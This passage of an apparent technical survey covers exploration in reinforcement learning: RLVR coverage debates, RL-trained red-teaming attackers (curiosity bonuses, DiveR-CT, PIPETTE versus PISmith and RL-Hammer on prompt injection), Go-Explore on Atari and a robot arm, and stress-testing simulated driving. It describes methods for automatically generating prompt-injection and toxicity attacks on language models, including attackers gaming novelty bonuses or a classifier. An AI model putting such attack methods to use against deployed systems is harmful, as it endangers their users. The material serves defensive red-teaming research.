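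Their final method, which puts most of its weight on such problems, scored 63.3% at pass@256 on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the method solved three more than the base model. On the other three benchmarks it finished within half a percentage point of the base model at pass@256, so it mostly preserved coverage. All these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models.

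Other work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but suggests the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the answer a model gives most often is correct. It recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves, because an average score hides them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which supports Yue and colleagues on one narrow kind of task.

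Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They first trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank in these pretrained networks but not in networks that started GRPO from random parameters. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. They argue that the same happens in language models, where training on hard problems extends what a model can solve, but forgetting outweighs the gain in familiar domains such as mathematics. Models have less to forget in unfamiliar domains, which would explain why prolonged training helped there.

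Guidance from outside the model has a clearer effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models by adding teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that training a model on a stronger model's solutions also extended its coverage.

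Attackers often begin in the unfamiliar regime, where they have little coverage to lose. The curriculum in *Climbing the Hill*, for instance, clearly widened its attacker's coverage. But pass@k counts the cases an attacker breaks, not the different ways it breaks them, so an attacker that broke every case through weakness A would have a perfect score at every k.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for attempts that differ from earlier ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added such a bonus to PPO. Their attacker was a small GPT-2 model, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the target's responses. In simplified notation, the attacker maximises

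R − β · KL + λ₀ · entropy + λ₁ · N_wording + λ₂ · N_meaning

R is the toxicity score. The two novelty terms compare each new prompt with all earlier prompts in training. N_wording falls as the new prompt shares more short word sequences with them, and N_meaning falls as the new prompt's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gets closer to theirs. The λs set the weight of each term.

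The novelty terms depend on what the attacker has already produced, but the entropy bonus does not, so a policy can be quite random and still sample from the same few prompts. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. A higher sampling temperature helped less than the novelty terms, and a stronger KL penalty increased variety but reduced success.

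With the full set of bonuses, the attacker matched ordinary PPO's success rate on a text-continuation task and produced much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often than ordinary PPO. Rewarding novelty therefore doesn't have to reduce the success rate, at least when ordinary training has settled on a mediocre approach.

Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew responses classified as toxic from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model that had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. The four examples in the main text do not look like real failures. In each, the target politely declines to answer a harmless question, often for a nonsensical reason, and the classifier assigns a toxicity probability between 51% and 94%. The attacker may have found many ways to mislead the classifier, and a novelty bonus rewards these as readily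 as it rewards different ways to make the target produce toxic text.

The weight of the bonus is hard to set. Suppose an attacker can use A with certainty and has used it so often that it earns no novelty, while an untried approach succeeds with probability q and earns a bonus of λ whether or not it succeeds. Repeating A earns 1 on average and trying something new earns q + λ, so novelty pays only if

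λ > 1 − q

For q = 0.01, λ must exceed 0.99. At that weight, an attacker can earn almost as much reward from repeated novel failures as from a reliable attack. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs tuning to stop novelty from dominating the reward, and that the best value may depend on the model and task.

Giving the bonus only to successful attempts removes the reward for novel failures, but also most of the incentive to look for new approaches. A new approach then gets an average reward of q · (1 + λ), and λ would have to exceed 99 to make it worthwhile. This bonus is more useful after the attacker has found B by chance. With λ = 0.5, B keeps an advantage of about +0.5 even when A always works, so training continues to reinforce it.

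*DiveR-CT* (2024) changes the trade-off by requiring attacks to reach a success threshold instead of maximising success. Above the threshold, more success adds no reward, and the remaining reward is for novelty. The method also compares each prompt with a changing set of targets, because the earlier reward for novelty in meaning stagnated during training. A developer still has to choose the threshold, and a lower one allows weaker but more varied attacks.

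### Goals, proportional sampling and a moving target

A trainer can also build variety into the task. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model produce a varied list of goals, each with its own test for success, and then trained the attacker to achieve whichever goal it was given. If A and B are separate goals, using A earns nothing when the goal is B, so training no longer favors A at B's expense. Naming B in the prompt may also raise its probability well above one in 10,000. However, the list has to include B, which is difficult if nobody has thought of it. Because the goals specify what the target should do wrong but not how to make it do so, Beutel and colleagues also rewarded the attacker for differing from its earlier attempts.

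*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, replace the objective itself. Instead of maximising expected reward, training aims for a policy that produces each output in proportion to its reward:

π(x) ∝ R(x)

If A and B were single outputs with equal rewards, the ideal policy would use each half the time. But real weaknesses correspond to many outputs, and if A has 100 times as many working phrasings as B, the ideal policy uses A 100 times as often. Attackers' objectives also often favour text that is likely under a reference model, to keep the text fluent. If that model produces A 100 times as often as B, the ideal policy does too. Proportional sampling therefore prevents the ratio from growing to 31,000 to 1, but doesn't make different kinds of failure equally common. The policy also has to find B before it can learn B's reward.

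Active Attacks (2025) periodically retrains the target on the attacks found so far, which lowers the reward for A and gives the attacker a reason to look for other failures. OpenAI's retraining of its browser agent has the same effect. But retraining doesn't make B any easier to find. In the two-failure example, disabling A leaves the initial policy with a success rate of 0.0001. For an attacker already trained to succeed 99.9% of the time with A, the probability of B has dropped to 0.00003. Restarting it from the initial policy would triple its chance of finding B, but the search would still take 10,000 attempts on average.

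### Different wording, same weakness

These methods all need some way to tell whether two successes are different. Retraining the target treats an attack as different if it still works on the retrained target, so if the target learns to resist only certain phrasings of A, a rephrased A counts as a new success. Novelty bonuses usually compare wording or embeddings, and an attacker can earn either kind of bonus by rephrasing the same attack.

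In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what this means for defenders. They ran two attack methods, *PISmith* and RL-Hammer, on 560 prompt-injection tasks and trained the target on each method's successful attacks. They then tested the trained targets against three attack methods absent from training, using 40 tasks from a different benchmark, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

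Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. Yet when He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the target on these attacks, the target trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to break afterwards. Its worst-case rate was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the target trained on RL-Hammer's. They suspect that PISmith applied the same few strategies to more tasks. PISmith's entropy bonus operates on tokens and weakens once attacks succeed. RL-Hammer has used rewards for differences in text, but its developers reported that the attacker earned them by changing capitalisation and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

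PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The method condenses these descriptions into a "dictionary" of recurring strategies, and another language model grades from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explains each new attack. The bonus is

success · (1 − grade)

so a rephrased version of a known strategy earns almost nothing, and neither does a novel failure. PIPETTE periodically rebuilds the dictionary but keeps the old strategies in it. Without them, the attacker could collect the bonus again by cycling back to an earlier strategy.

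The table shows worst-case attack success rates against the retrained targets, grouped by the source of the attacks used to retrain them. Supervised training here means training the target to copy its own behaviour from runs without an attack.

| Target and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
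| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

With 40 test tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defender than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows, but two of those differences are one and two tasks. Only the first row, with a difference of eight tasks, is strong evidence that attacks can succeed more often and still produce a weaker defender. PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest rate in every row, although the margin over the better alternative ranges from three to six tasks.

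PIPETTE also broke slightly more training tasks than PISmith on Qwen3-4B (70.54%) and considerably more on Llama-3.1-8B (41.07% compared with 27.32%), so its bonus for variety did not lower its success rate in these runs. Because it collected more attacks, and more varied ones, the comparison does not show that variety caused the better defence. Training the target on equal numbers of attacks from each method would be a cleaner test.

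He et al. also measured variety directly, by grading how well each method's dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks. PIPETTE reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B, while RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20 and 0.35. This measure favours PIPETTE, whose attacker was trained on the same kind of grade. It is also subject to the grader's errors, since an attacker could earn the bonus by making an old strategy look new to the language models that describe and grade it. The retrained target's resistance to unseen attacks is better evidence of useful variety because it does not depend on those grades. An archive that keeps the best attack of each type has the same problem, because its designer must decide what counts as a type.

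## Go-Explore and its results in games and robotics

A novelty bonus rewards the policy for reaching something new, but the policy still has to find its way back before it can explore further. Go-Explore stores the places its search has reached and returns to them directly. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced the method in *Go-Explore* (2019) on two Atari games in which a player may need hundreds of exact actions to get from one reward to the next. In 2021 they extended it to more games and a simulated robot arm.

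### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues trace the failures of earlier exploration methods to two faults. In *detachment*, the agent loses track of a promising area before fully exploring it. In *derailment*, the random actions used for exploration prevent the agent from returning to such an area.

The Go-Explore paper's example of detachment is an agent that starts each attempt between two mazes and earns a bonus for entering unfamiliar states. The agent explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze by chance and collects all the bonuses there. The route back to the unexplored half of the west maze now offers no bonus, because the agent collected those bonuses on its first visit. Training on the east maze has probably also overwritten what the network had learned about the western route. Restoring the bonuses over time doesn't solve the problem, because the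 same sequence can repeat. On the two-chain lock in the PC-PG paper, PPO with a novelty bonus similarly reached the end of one chain and did not go back to explore the other.

Detachment is worse without an exploration bonus. Ecoffet and colleagues say it is almost guaranteed when training maximises expected reward alone, because nothing draws the policy to an area that has not yet yielded reward.

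Derailment occurs because most methods take random actions throughout each attempt. Suppose that reaching a distant room takes 200 exact actions and 2% of the agent's actions are random. The agent gets there without a random action in fewer than 2% of attempts. If only 0.2% of actions are random, it gets there 67% of the time, but after arriving it tries something random only once in 500 actions. Some methods reduce randomness during training, but by the time the agent can reach the room reliably, little randomness remains for exploring it.

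An entropy bonus encourages randomness along the entire route, including the part that the agent has to repeat exactly. A policy could in principle be nearly certain in familiar states and random in new ones. Since neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that they behave this way.

### The archive

The simplest version of Go-Explore needs a simulator that can save and restore its state. The archive starts with only the opening state, and the search then repeats five steps:

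1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, giving more weight to promising cells.
2. Restore the simulator to the state stored for that cell.
3. Take random actions, up to 100 in Atari games and 30 with the robot arm.
4. Map every state visited along the way to a cell.
5. Add new cells to the archive. If a cell is already there, replace its entry when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

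A *cell* is a group of similar states treated as one. Each cell's entry holds a saved state, the actions that led there from the start, the score so far and the number of steps. In Atari games, each random action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the agent typically keeps moving the same way for over a second instead of jittering on the spot. This exploration phase uses no neural network.

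Reward affects which route the archive keeps for each cell, but the archive can grow without it, so the search can make progress even if it has found no reward.

Go-Explore takes its rule of keeping the best entry for each cell from MAP-Elites, an earlier search algorithm. The idea of exploring outwards from a store of known states goes back at least to E³, one of the algorithms that provably solve long chains. E³ treats every state separately, which is impossible when the states are video game images. Go-Explore makes the idea practical by grouping states into cells.

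A drawback of grouping states into cells is that a better route to cell B does not automatically improve a stored route that continues from B to C. The new route may reach B in a slightly different state, so the stored actions from B onwards might no longer work. Go-Explore therefore leaves the longer route unchanged.

### Which cell to return to

In the 2021 version with image cells, the chance of choosing a cell is proportional to

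W = 1 / √(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell. A cell visited once has a weight of 0.71 and a cell visited 99 times has a weight of 0.1, so the search is seven times as likely to return to the newer one. No weight ever reaches zero, which keeps every stored cell available.

A designer who knows the game can add to this rule. For one version of Montezuma's Revenge, a game about collecting keys and avoiding hazards in a maze of rooms, Ecoffet and colleagues used

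0.1^(L − l) · ( W + (2 − h)/10 + k )

L is the highest level in the archive and l is the cell's level, so a cell one level behind gets a tenth of the weight. h is the number of neighbouring cells to the left and right that are already in the archive, and including it favours cells at the edge of the explored area. The last term, k, is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 otherwise. Similar additions made no substantial difference on Pitfall, a jungle treasure-hunting game.

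The ten-step lock shows how much the choice of cell can matter. If each cell is the number of correct choices so far, and the search takes one random step after each return, then always returning to the newest cell takes four tries per step on average, or about 40 in total. If the search instead chooses cells uniformly, it spends many tries on steps it has already solved. With n cells in the archive, only one try in 4n makes progress on average, so the average total is 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220. Guessing the whole sequence from the beginning each time takes over a million tries on average.

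The archive contains only the places reached, so a random step can repeat a mistake that a person keeping notes would avoid.

Always choosing the newest cell works best here because none of the lock's stored states is a dead end. In a maze, the newest cell may be a dead end, so it is safer to return to cells across the archive. On the lock, doing so adds little work compared with the million guesses that either rule avoids.

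### Too many cells or too few

If every distinct image were its own cell, the archive would fill up with near-duplicates. If cells are too broad, a new room falls into the same cell as an old one, and the search never explores from the new room.

The 2019 version shrank each game image to a greyscale picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades. Ecoffet and colleagues had tuned these settings for Montezuma's Revenge, and they failed on Pitfall, where the search found about 22 of the 255 rooms and no reward. It found most of its cells within the first 500 million frames (a frame is one image of the game, which runs at 60 per second). Many rooms in Pitfall look almost identical, so they could not be distinguished in the shrunken images. With 16 shades instead of eight, the search found up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory, but still no reward.

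The 2021 version adjusts the width, height and number of shades as the search proceeds. At regular intervals it tries out different settings on a sample of up to 10,000 recent images and keeps the ones with the highest value of

H / √( |n/T − 1| + 1 )

Here n is the number of cells that the settings produce from the sample and T is a target number. H measures how evenly the images are spread over the cells, from 0 when they are all in one to 1 when each cell has the same share:

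H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where pᵢ is the share of images in cell i.

With a target of 1,000 cells, an even spread over 1,000 cells scores 1, over 4,000 cells 0.5, and over only ten cells 0.71. The formula therefore penalises a surplus of cells much more than a shortage, and H serves to rule out settings that put most images in a few cells. With these adjustable cells, the exploration phase found routes on Pitfall that scored 6,945 on average.

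Hand-made cells use *domain knowledge*, information about the particular task. In Pitfall, a cell is the room number plus the agent's approximate position. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also includes the level and the keys held. Small hand-written programs extract these features from the screen. Only the archive uses the features, and the final policy takes the ordinary image as input. On Pitfall, hand-made cells increased the number of rooms the 2019 search reached from 22 to all 255.

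### Turning a route into a policy

The exploration phase produces a list of actions, which works only if the game responds identically every time. Researchers therefore test Atari agents with *sticky actions*, which repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time in place of the one it chose, so a memorised list soon fails.

In a second phase, *robustification*, Go-Explore trains a neural network to cope with this randomness. It uses the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen introduced in 2018. The agent starts near the end of a stored route, and PPO trains it until it does at least as well from there as the route did. The starting point then moves slightly earlier, and the process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning.

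On the ten-step lock, the agent would start at the last step, where a uniform random guess earns the reward one time in four. Once PPO had learned that step, training would move to the ninth, where again only one choice is unfamiliar, so the odds of earning the reward would never be much worse than one in four. Policy-gradient theory suggests this remedy, because training starts in states that a good policy visits.

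The backward algorithm was unreliable with a single route. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge with image cells, it succeeded in 40% of attempts with one route and in all five attempts with ten. The exploration phase finds routes automatically, so producing ten requires only more computing time, whereas ten human demonstrations require an expert player.

PPO still maximises the game's reward, so the policy can depart from the route to drop detours and find better actions. In the 2021 experiments, the exploration phase on Montezuma's Revenge averaged 24,758 points and the final policies averaged 43,791. On Gravitar, however, the average fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The exploration scores come from a predictable game, so a policy that has to cope with sticky actions may be unable to match them.

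### Returning with a policy trained by PPO

Go-Explore can also work without restoring the simulator. In *policy-based Go-Explore*, a neural network trained with PPO learns to return to the chosen cell. The network is a *goal-conditioned policy*, which receives a target cell as input along with the current state.

Distant targets are hard to learn to reach, so the policy follows the best stored route one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for each cell along the route and 3 for the last. It may skip ahead by up to nine cells, so it can take shortcuts. Some copies of the agent replay stored routes so the network can learn from rare successes more than once.

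After the agent arrives, it is equally likely to explore by taking random actions or by using the same policy to pursue new targets, such as a neighbouring cell that is not yet in the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues found that pursuing targets eventually discovered about four times as many new cells as random actions. There was no difference at the start of training, because the policy had not yet learned to move around.

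This version also makes randomness depend on progress. If the agent has gone t steps beyond the expected time without reaching its target, the network's scores for the actions are divided by

1 + (0.01 · t)²

before the softmax. After 100 such steps the scores are halved, and a choice that was 99% to 1% becomes about 91% to 9%. The agent stays close to its usual behaviour while it makes progress and becomes more random only when stuck, which an ordinary entropy bonus can't do.

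Go-Explore uses PPO to update its network in both phases of learning that involve one, so the update rule alone cannot explain why PPO fails on these games. Go-Explore changes where each attempt begins, which targets the agent pursues and, in the policy-based version, which rewards it receives along the way. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in gathering useful data.

### Scores on Atari games

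The following scores are averages for trained policies with sticky actions. The earlier best results come from 23 algorithms and variants tested under the same conditions.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best | 11,618 | 0 |
| Image cells, restored states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Hand-made cells, restored states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Hand-made cells, policy-based | 97,728 | 20,093 |

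Pitfall's rewards are both sparse and deceptive. The game has only 32 treasures, and many actions lose a few points, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to stand still or move back and forth near the start. With image cells, Go-Explore scores 6,954 points, which is only about 8% above the average human score of 6,463 and far below a human expert's 47,821.

Go-Explore's 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge exceed the human world record of 1.2 million, but the score overstates how much it explored. Reaching the end of the third level is a better measure, because later levels are nearly identical to the third and an agent that has learned it can keep collecting points by repeating what it knows. In the 2019 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies on routes that ended with the third level, and the policies went on to complete about 50 levels on average.

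Using image cells, Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies for 11 games that were known to be hard to explore or that the best algorithms still could not solve. The policies scored above the average human on all 11 games. They also beat the previous best score on ten and tied it on Freeway, where both reached the maximum. For the other 44 games in the benchmark, the researchers ran only the exploration phase. It found action sequences with above-human scores on every game, but these sequences rely on the game being predictable and are not policies that could play under test conditions.

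Agent57, published at about the same time, also reached above-human scores on all the games. It learns many value functions that weigh novelty bonuses differently, and it has no archive of states to return to. It trained for 100 billion frames per game, compared with 30 or 40 billion for Go-Explore. Go-Explore scored higher on seven of the 11 games, including Montezuma's Revenge (43,791 to 9,352), and Agent57 on four, including Pitfall (18,756 to 6,954). Agent57's test was easier because it had no sticky actions. An archive is evidently not the only way to solve these games, and better novelty bonuses can also produce high scores when the training budget is large enough.

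### The robot arm

In the robot-arm task, an arm with nine joints must place an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO on its own never received a reward in any of its five runs for each shelf.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested PPO with a novelty bonus, using the same hand-made cells as Go-Explore. A cell records the gripper's position to the nearest half-metre cube, whether it is touching or grasping the object, whether the object is on the target shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch. The bonus for entering a cell is 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts that have entered it. PPO with this bonus found no reward in ten runs per shelf, each of 2 billion frames.

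Go-Explore's exploration phase found successful routes for all four shelves in 20 million frames. After a billion frames, 50 times as many, PPO with a novelty bonus had found only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found. The backward algorithm then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. All of these runs took fewer than 2 billion frames, so a smaller budget does not explain why the novelty-bonus runs failed.

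The robustification result is the most direct evidence that PPO can learn the task. PPO received no learning signal when it started from the usual position, but it learned to place the object almost every time when it started partway along successful routes. Robustification also included some direct imitation of the stored routes, so the starting positions may not explain all of the improvement.

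Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure of the novelty bonus to derailment. In all 20 runs they examined, the arm grasped the object at least once. But in 18 of them, it reached the grasping cells less than a tenth as often as the cells for only touching the object. In another run it never lifted the object, and in the last it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. Grasping cells were often among the least visited, so they carried some of the largest bonuses, yet the arm could not return to them reliably.

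These counts show that the arm had trouble repeating a grasp, but not why. Random actions might have spoiled a grasp the policy had learned, or PPO might not have learned the grasp from the few successful examples. Running the trained policies without random actions would help distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of Go-Explore's success came from restoring states. The novelty-bonus runs had to start from the beginning each time, while Go-Explore could resume from states where the arm already held the object. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test policy-based Go-Explore on the arm.

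### Is restoring the simulator an unfair advantage?

The 2019 results set off a debate about whether an agent should be allowed to restore saved states. Frame counts understate the advantage of restoring them, because they leave out the frames the agent would otherwise need to return to each cell. With hand-made cells, the 2019 search completed the third level of Montezuma's Revenge after about 173 million frames. Replaying each route from the start would have taken about 12 billion. For the full runs on Pitfall, replaying would have raised the count from 4 billion frames to about a trillion.

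Ecoffet and colleagues reply that many applications need a policy that can handle randomness only after training. Robots usually train in simulators, which can save and restore their states, so the researchers see no reason not to use this ability. This is a good argument for robotics, but it doesn't apply when a policy has to learn directly from a real system.

Restoring states is not enough by itself. UCT, a standard planning algorithm, also searches inside the game simulator, but it scores 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Another planner, Fractal Monte Carlo, reaches 5,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. Both replan from scratch after every action and keep no lasting record of the states they have visited.

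Policy-based Go-Explore shows that an archive can work without restoring states. It scored far above the previous best on both games, but much lower than the version that restores states when both used the same kind of cells. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, after 12 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion on Pitfall. DTSIL, developed independently by another team, also combines an archive with a policy that learns to return. After 3.2 billion frames, it trailed policy-based Go-Explore by about 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall, even though it was tested without sticky actions, which makes the games easier. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that DTSIL scored lower because it explored only with random actions and did not increase randomness when the agent got stuck.

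### Hand-made and learned cells

Hand-made cells specify which differences matter to the search, and using them raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold. The same information helps a novelty bonus much less. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a count-based bonus with the same hand-made features scored 12,240, close to the best result without them. The cells alone therefore do not explain Go-Explore's advantage, but its highest scores still depend on cells designed by someone who understands the game.

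Even with an archive, a search can explore poorly if it uses the wrong test for whether two states match. A method by Dong and colleagues also stores states and returns to them with a trained policy, but it scored only about 1,000 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it compared images too literally, so an agent standing in the right place would not count as having returned if an enemy had moved. The method also could store only a fixed number of states, which may have been too few.

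A *learned* cell would take its features from a neural network instead of a person or a shrunken image. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested taking these features from the inner layers of a network trained to play the game, to compress and reconstruct images, or to predict what happens next. For games such as Pitfall, where different rooms look alike, they proposed including earlier observations so that the cell reflects how the agent got there. Their 2021 paper still lists learned cells as future work, so its results are evidence only for cells based on shrunken images or hand-made features.

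Learned cells would still involve a tradeoff in size. Broader cells keep the archive small, but they make random actions less likely to reach the next cell. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that realistic simulations will need both learned cells and a trained policy for exploring between them. An error in the learned features could also make the search miss part of the environment, as the image cells made it miss rooms in Pitfall.

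### Lucky routes and computing costs

A search in a predictable simulator can find routes that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, either directly or by a safe but longer bridge. If the simulator repeats the same traffic every time, Go-Explore can save its progress after each lucky step until it has crossed the road directly. This route is shorter, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. Robustification then fails because no policy can safely cross the road directly when the traffic changes.

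One remedy is to train on many stored routes, some of which may use the bridge. Another is policy-based Go-Explore, which has to repeat the crossing in different traffic and can measure how often it succeeds. Ecoffet and colleagues did not need this check for the Atari games and did not test it. The problem was not serious in their experiments, but these games were designed for human players, who can't time their actions perfectly either.

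Go-Explore also needs a large amount of gameplay. For most games, it used ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each and 10 billion frames of robustification, for a total of 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of continuous play. Ape-X, an earlier distributed algorithm, used 22 billion. Many older algorithms used far fewer, though Ecoffet and colleagues note that several of them had stopped improving.

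Finding a route can take much less computation than learning to repeat it. In the 2019 experiments with image cells, 57 of 100 search runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and those runs took about 11 hours each on a single machine. Robustification took 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors. A search for failures may be able to skip this second phase, since one recorded sequence is enough to show that a simulated system can fail.

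In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring route exploited a little-known bug in the game that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues had to remove these routes before training a policy, but they point out that finding such bugs is valuable to developers. They also suggest directing the search at simulated catastrophes, so that a robot could learn from them before operating in the real world.

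## Searching for crashes in simulated driving

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used Go-Explore to search a driving simulation for cases where a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. They also trained a searcher with PPO on the same problem, which makes their study the most direct comparison of an archive method with a policy gradient for finding rare failures.

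### The most likely failure

Both searchers used *adaptive stress testing* (AST), a way of using a simulator to look for a system's failures. The searcher controls the *disturbances*, the things chance would otherwise decide, such as a pedestrian's movements or the error in a sensor reading. The system under test responds as it normally would. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, software that helps aircraft avoid each other.

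A searcher with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, for example, and no driver could avoid it. AST therefore looks for the *most likely* sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximise P(a₀ | s₀) · P(a₁ | s₁) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ), subject to the sequence ending in E

Here aₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, and E is the set of states that count as failures. The probabilities come from a model of the environment, such as how pedestrians usually walk. The searcher's reward at each step is

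- 0 if the simulation has reached a failure
- −∞ if time has run out without one
- log P(aₜ | sₜ) otherwise

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely failure. (Koren and Kochenderfer's printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward unlikely disturbances. Their text describes the opposite, and Lee and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign.)

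In their experiments, Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the infinite penalty with 100,000 and the log-probability with −M. M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations an action lies from the average action.

### Why the reward is deceptive

Suppose a collision requires disturbances of two standard deviations for 30 steps, for a total disturbance penalty of 60. Average actions incur no disturbance penalty but never cause a collision, so they score −100,000. The collision scores far better, but the searcher can't learn this until it finds one.

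Until PPO finds a crash, every rollout receives the same penalty of 100,000, so scores differ only by the smaller penalties for disturbances. A rollout that narrowly misses the pedestrian after 20 steps, each with a disturbance two standard deviations from the mean, scores −100,040. That is 40 worse than a rollout with average disturbances, so PPO makes the near miss less likely. The step penalty in the Island Navigation puzzle misled language models in a similar way.

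The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, an extra reward term that measures how close a failed attempt came. At a crosswalk, for example, the searcher can lose more points the farther the car ends up from the pedestrian. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used this term with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. In all three scenarios, TRPO found collisions that were more probable than those found by tree search, including in one where the pedestrian had to turn towards the car. A policy gradient can therefore find unusual failures when the reward reflects how close each attempt came.

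### Three versions of a crosswalk

In Koren and Kochenderfer's simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. A simple traffic-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls the car. Their version ignores pedestrians who are not yet in the road.

At each step, the searcher chooses six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. It knows the starting conditions and its own earlier actions but not the state of the simulator. The experiment had three settings:

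| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Length | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Distance heuristic | Yes | No | No |

In the easy setting, average actions cause a collision, so the best possible reward is 0. The other settings need unlikely actions.

PPO trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and used no entropy bonus. *Monte Carlo tree search* built a tree of action sequences and favoured branches that had scored well or been tried rarely. Tree search and Go-Explore both drew new actions uniformly from the permitted range.

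### Cells for a black box

In Atari games, Go-Explore grouped situations into cells using the game's image, but a simulator under test may not reveal its state. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore used only the step number and the latest action:

cell = hash(t, ãₜ)

where ãₜ is the action after rounding to a coarse grid, and the hash turns the pair into an index. To return to a cell, the search replays the stored actions from the start.

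These cells leave out most of what has happened. A pedestrian who has walked normally for 20 steps shares a cell with one who has been rushing towards the car if their next actions are similar. If the archive scores each route by its reward so far, it keeps the ordinary walk, so the deceptive reward that affects PPO partly affects this search too.

The rule for choosing a cell offsets some of this. Before normalisation, a cell's weight is

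v · (1 + c)

where v is the cell's estimated value and c is a bonus that shrinks as the search chooses or visits the cell more often. With the paper's settings, the bracket is about 4.5 for a cell that the search has visited once but never started from, and about 1.4 after it has started from the cell once. New cells therefore get attention even if they have led to nothing.

The search updates the value after each visit:

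v ← v + (r + 0.99 · v_next − v) / N

Here r is the cell's reward, N is the number of visits, and v_next is the highest value among the cells that directly follow it. The search passes each update back to earlier cells, so after it finds a failure, it returns more often to the steps that led there. Rewards are never positive, so the search has to shift or rescale the values before it can favour the higher ones. Koren and Kochenderfer don't explain how it does this.

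### Which searchers found a collision

Each searcher ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Setting | PPO | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Found the most likely failures | Found failures, with little later improvement | Found the least likely failures |
| Medium | Found none | Found more likely failures than Go-Explore | Found failures |
| Hard | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

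PPO outperformed the other methods when it had the heuristic and average actions caused a collision. Without either advantage, it found no crashes. The medium and hard settings differ only in the length and number of steps, but that difference was enough to make tree search fail. After adjusting for the number of steps, Koren and Kochenderfer found that Go-Explore did about as well in the hard setting as in the medium one.

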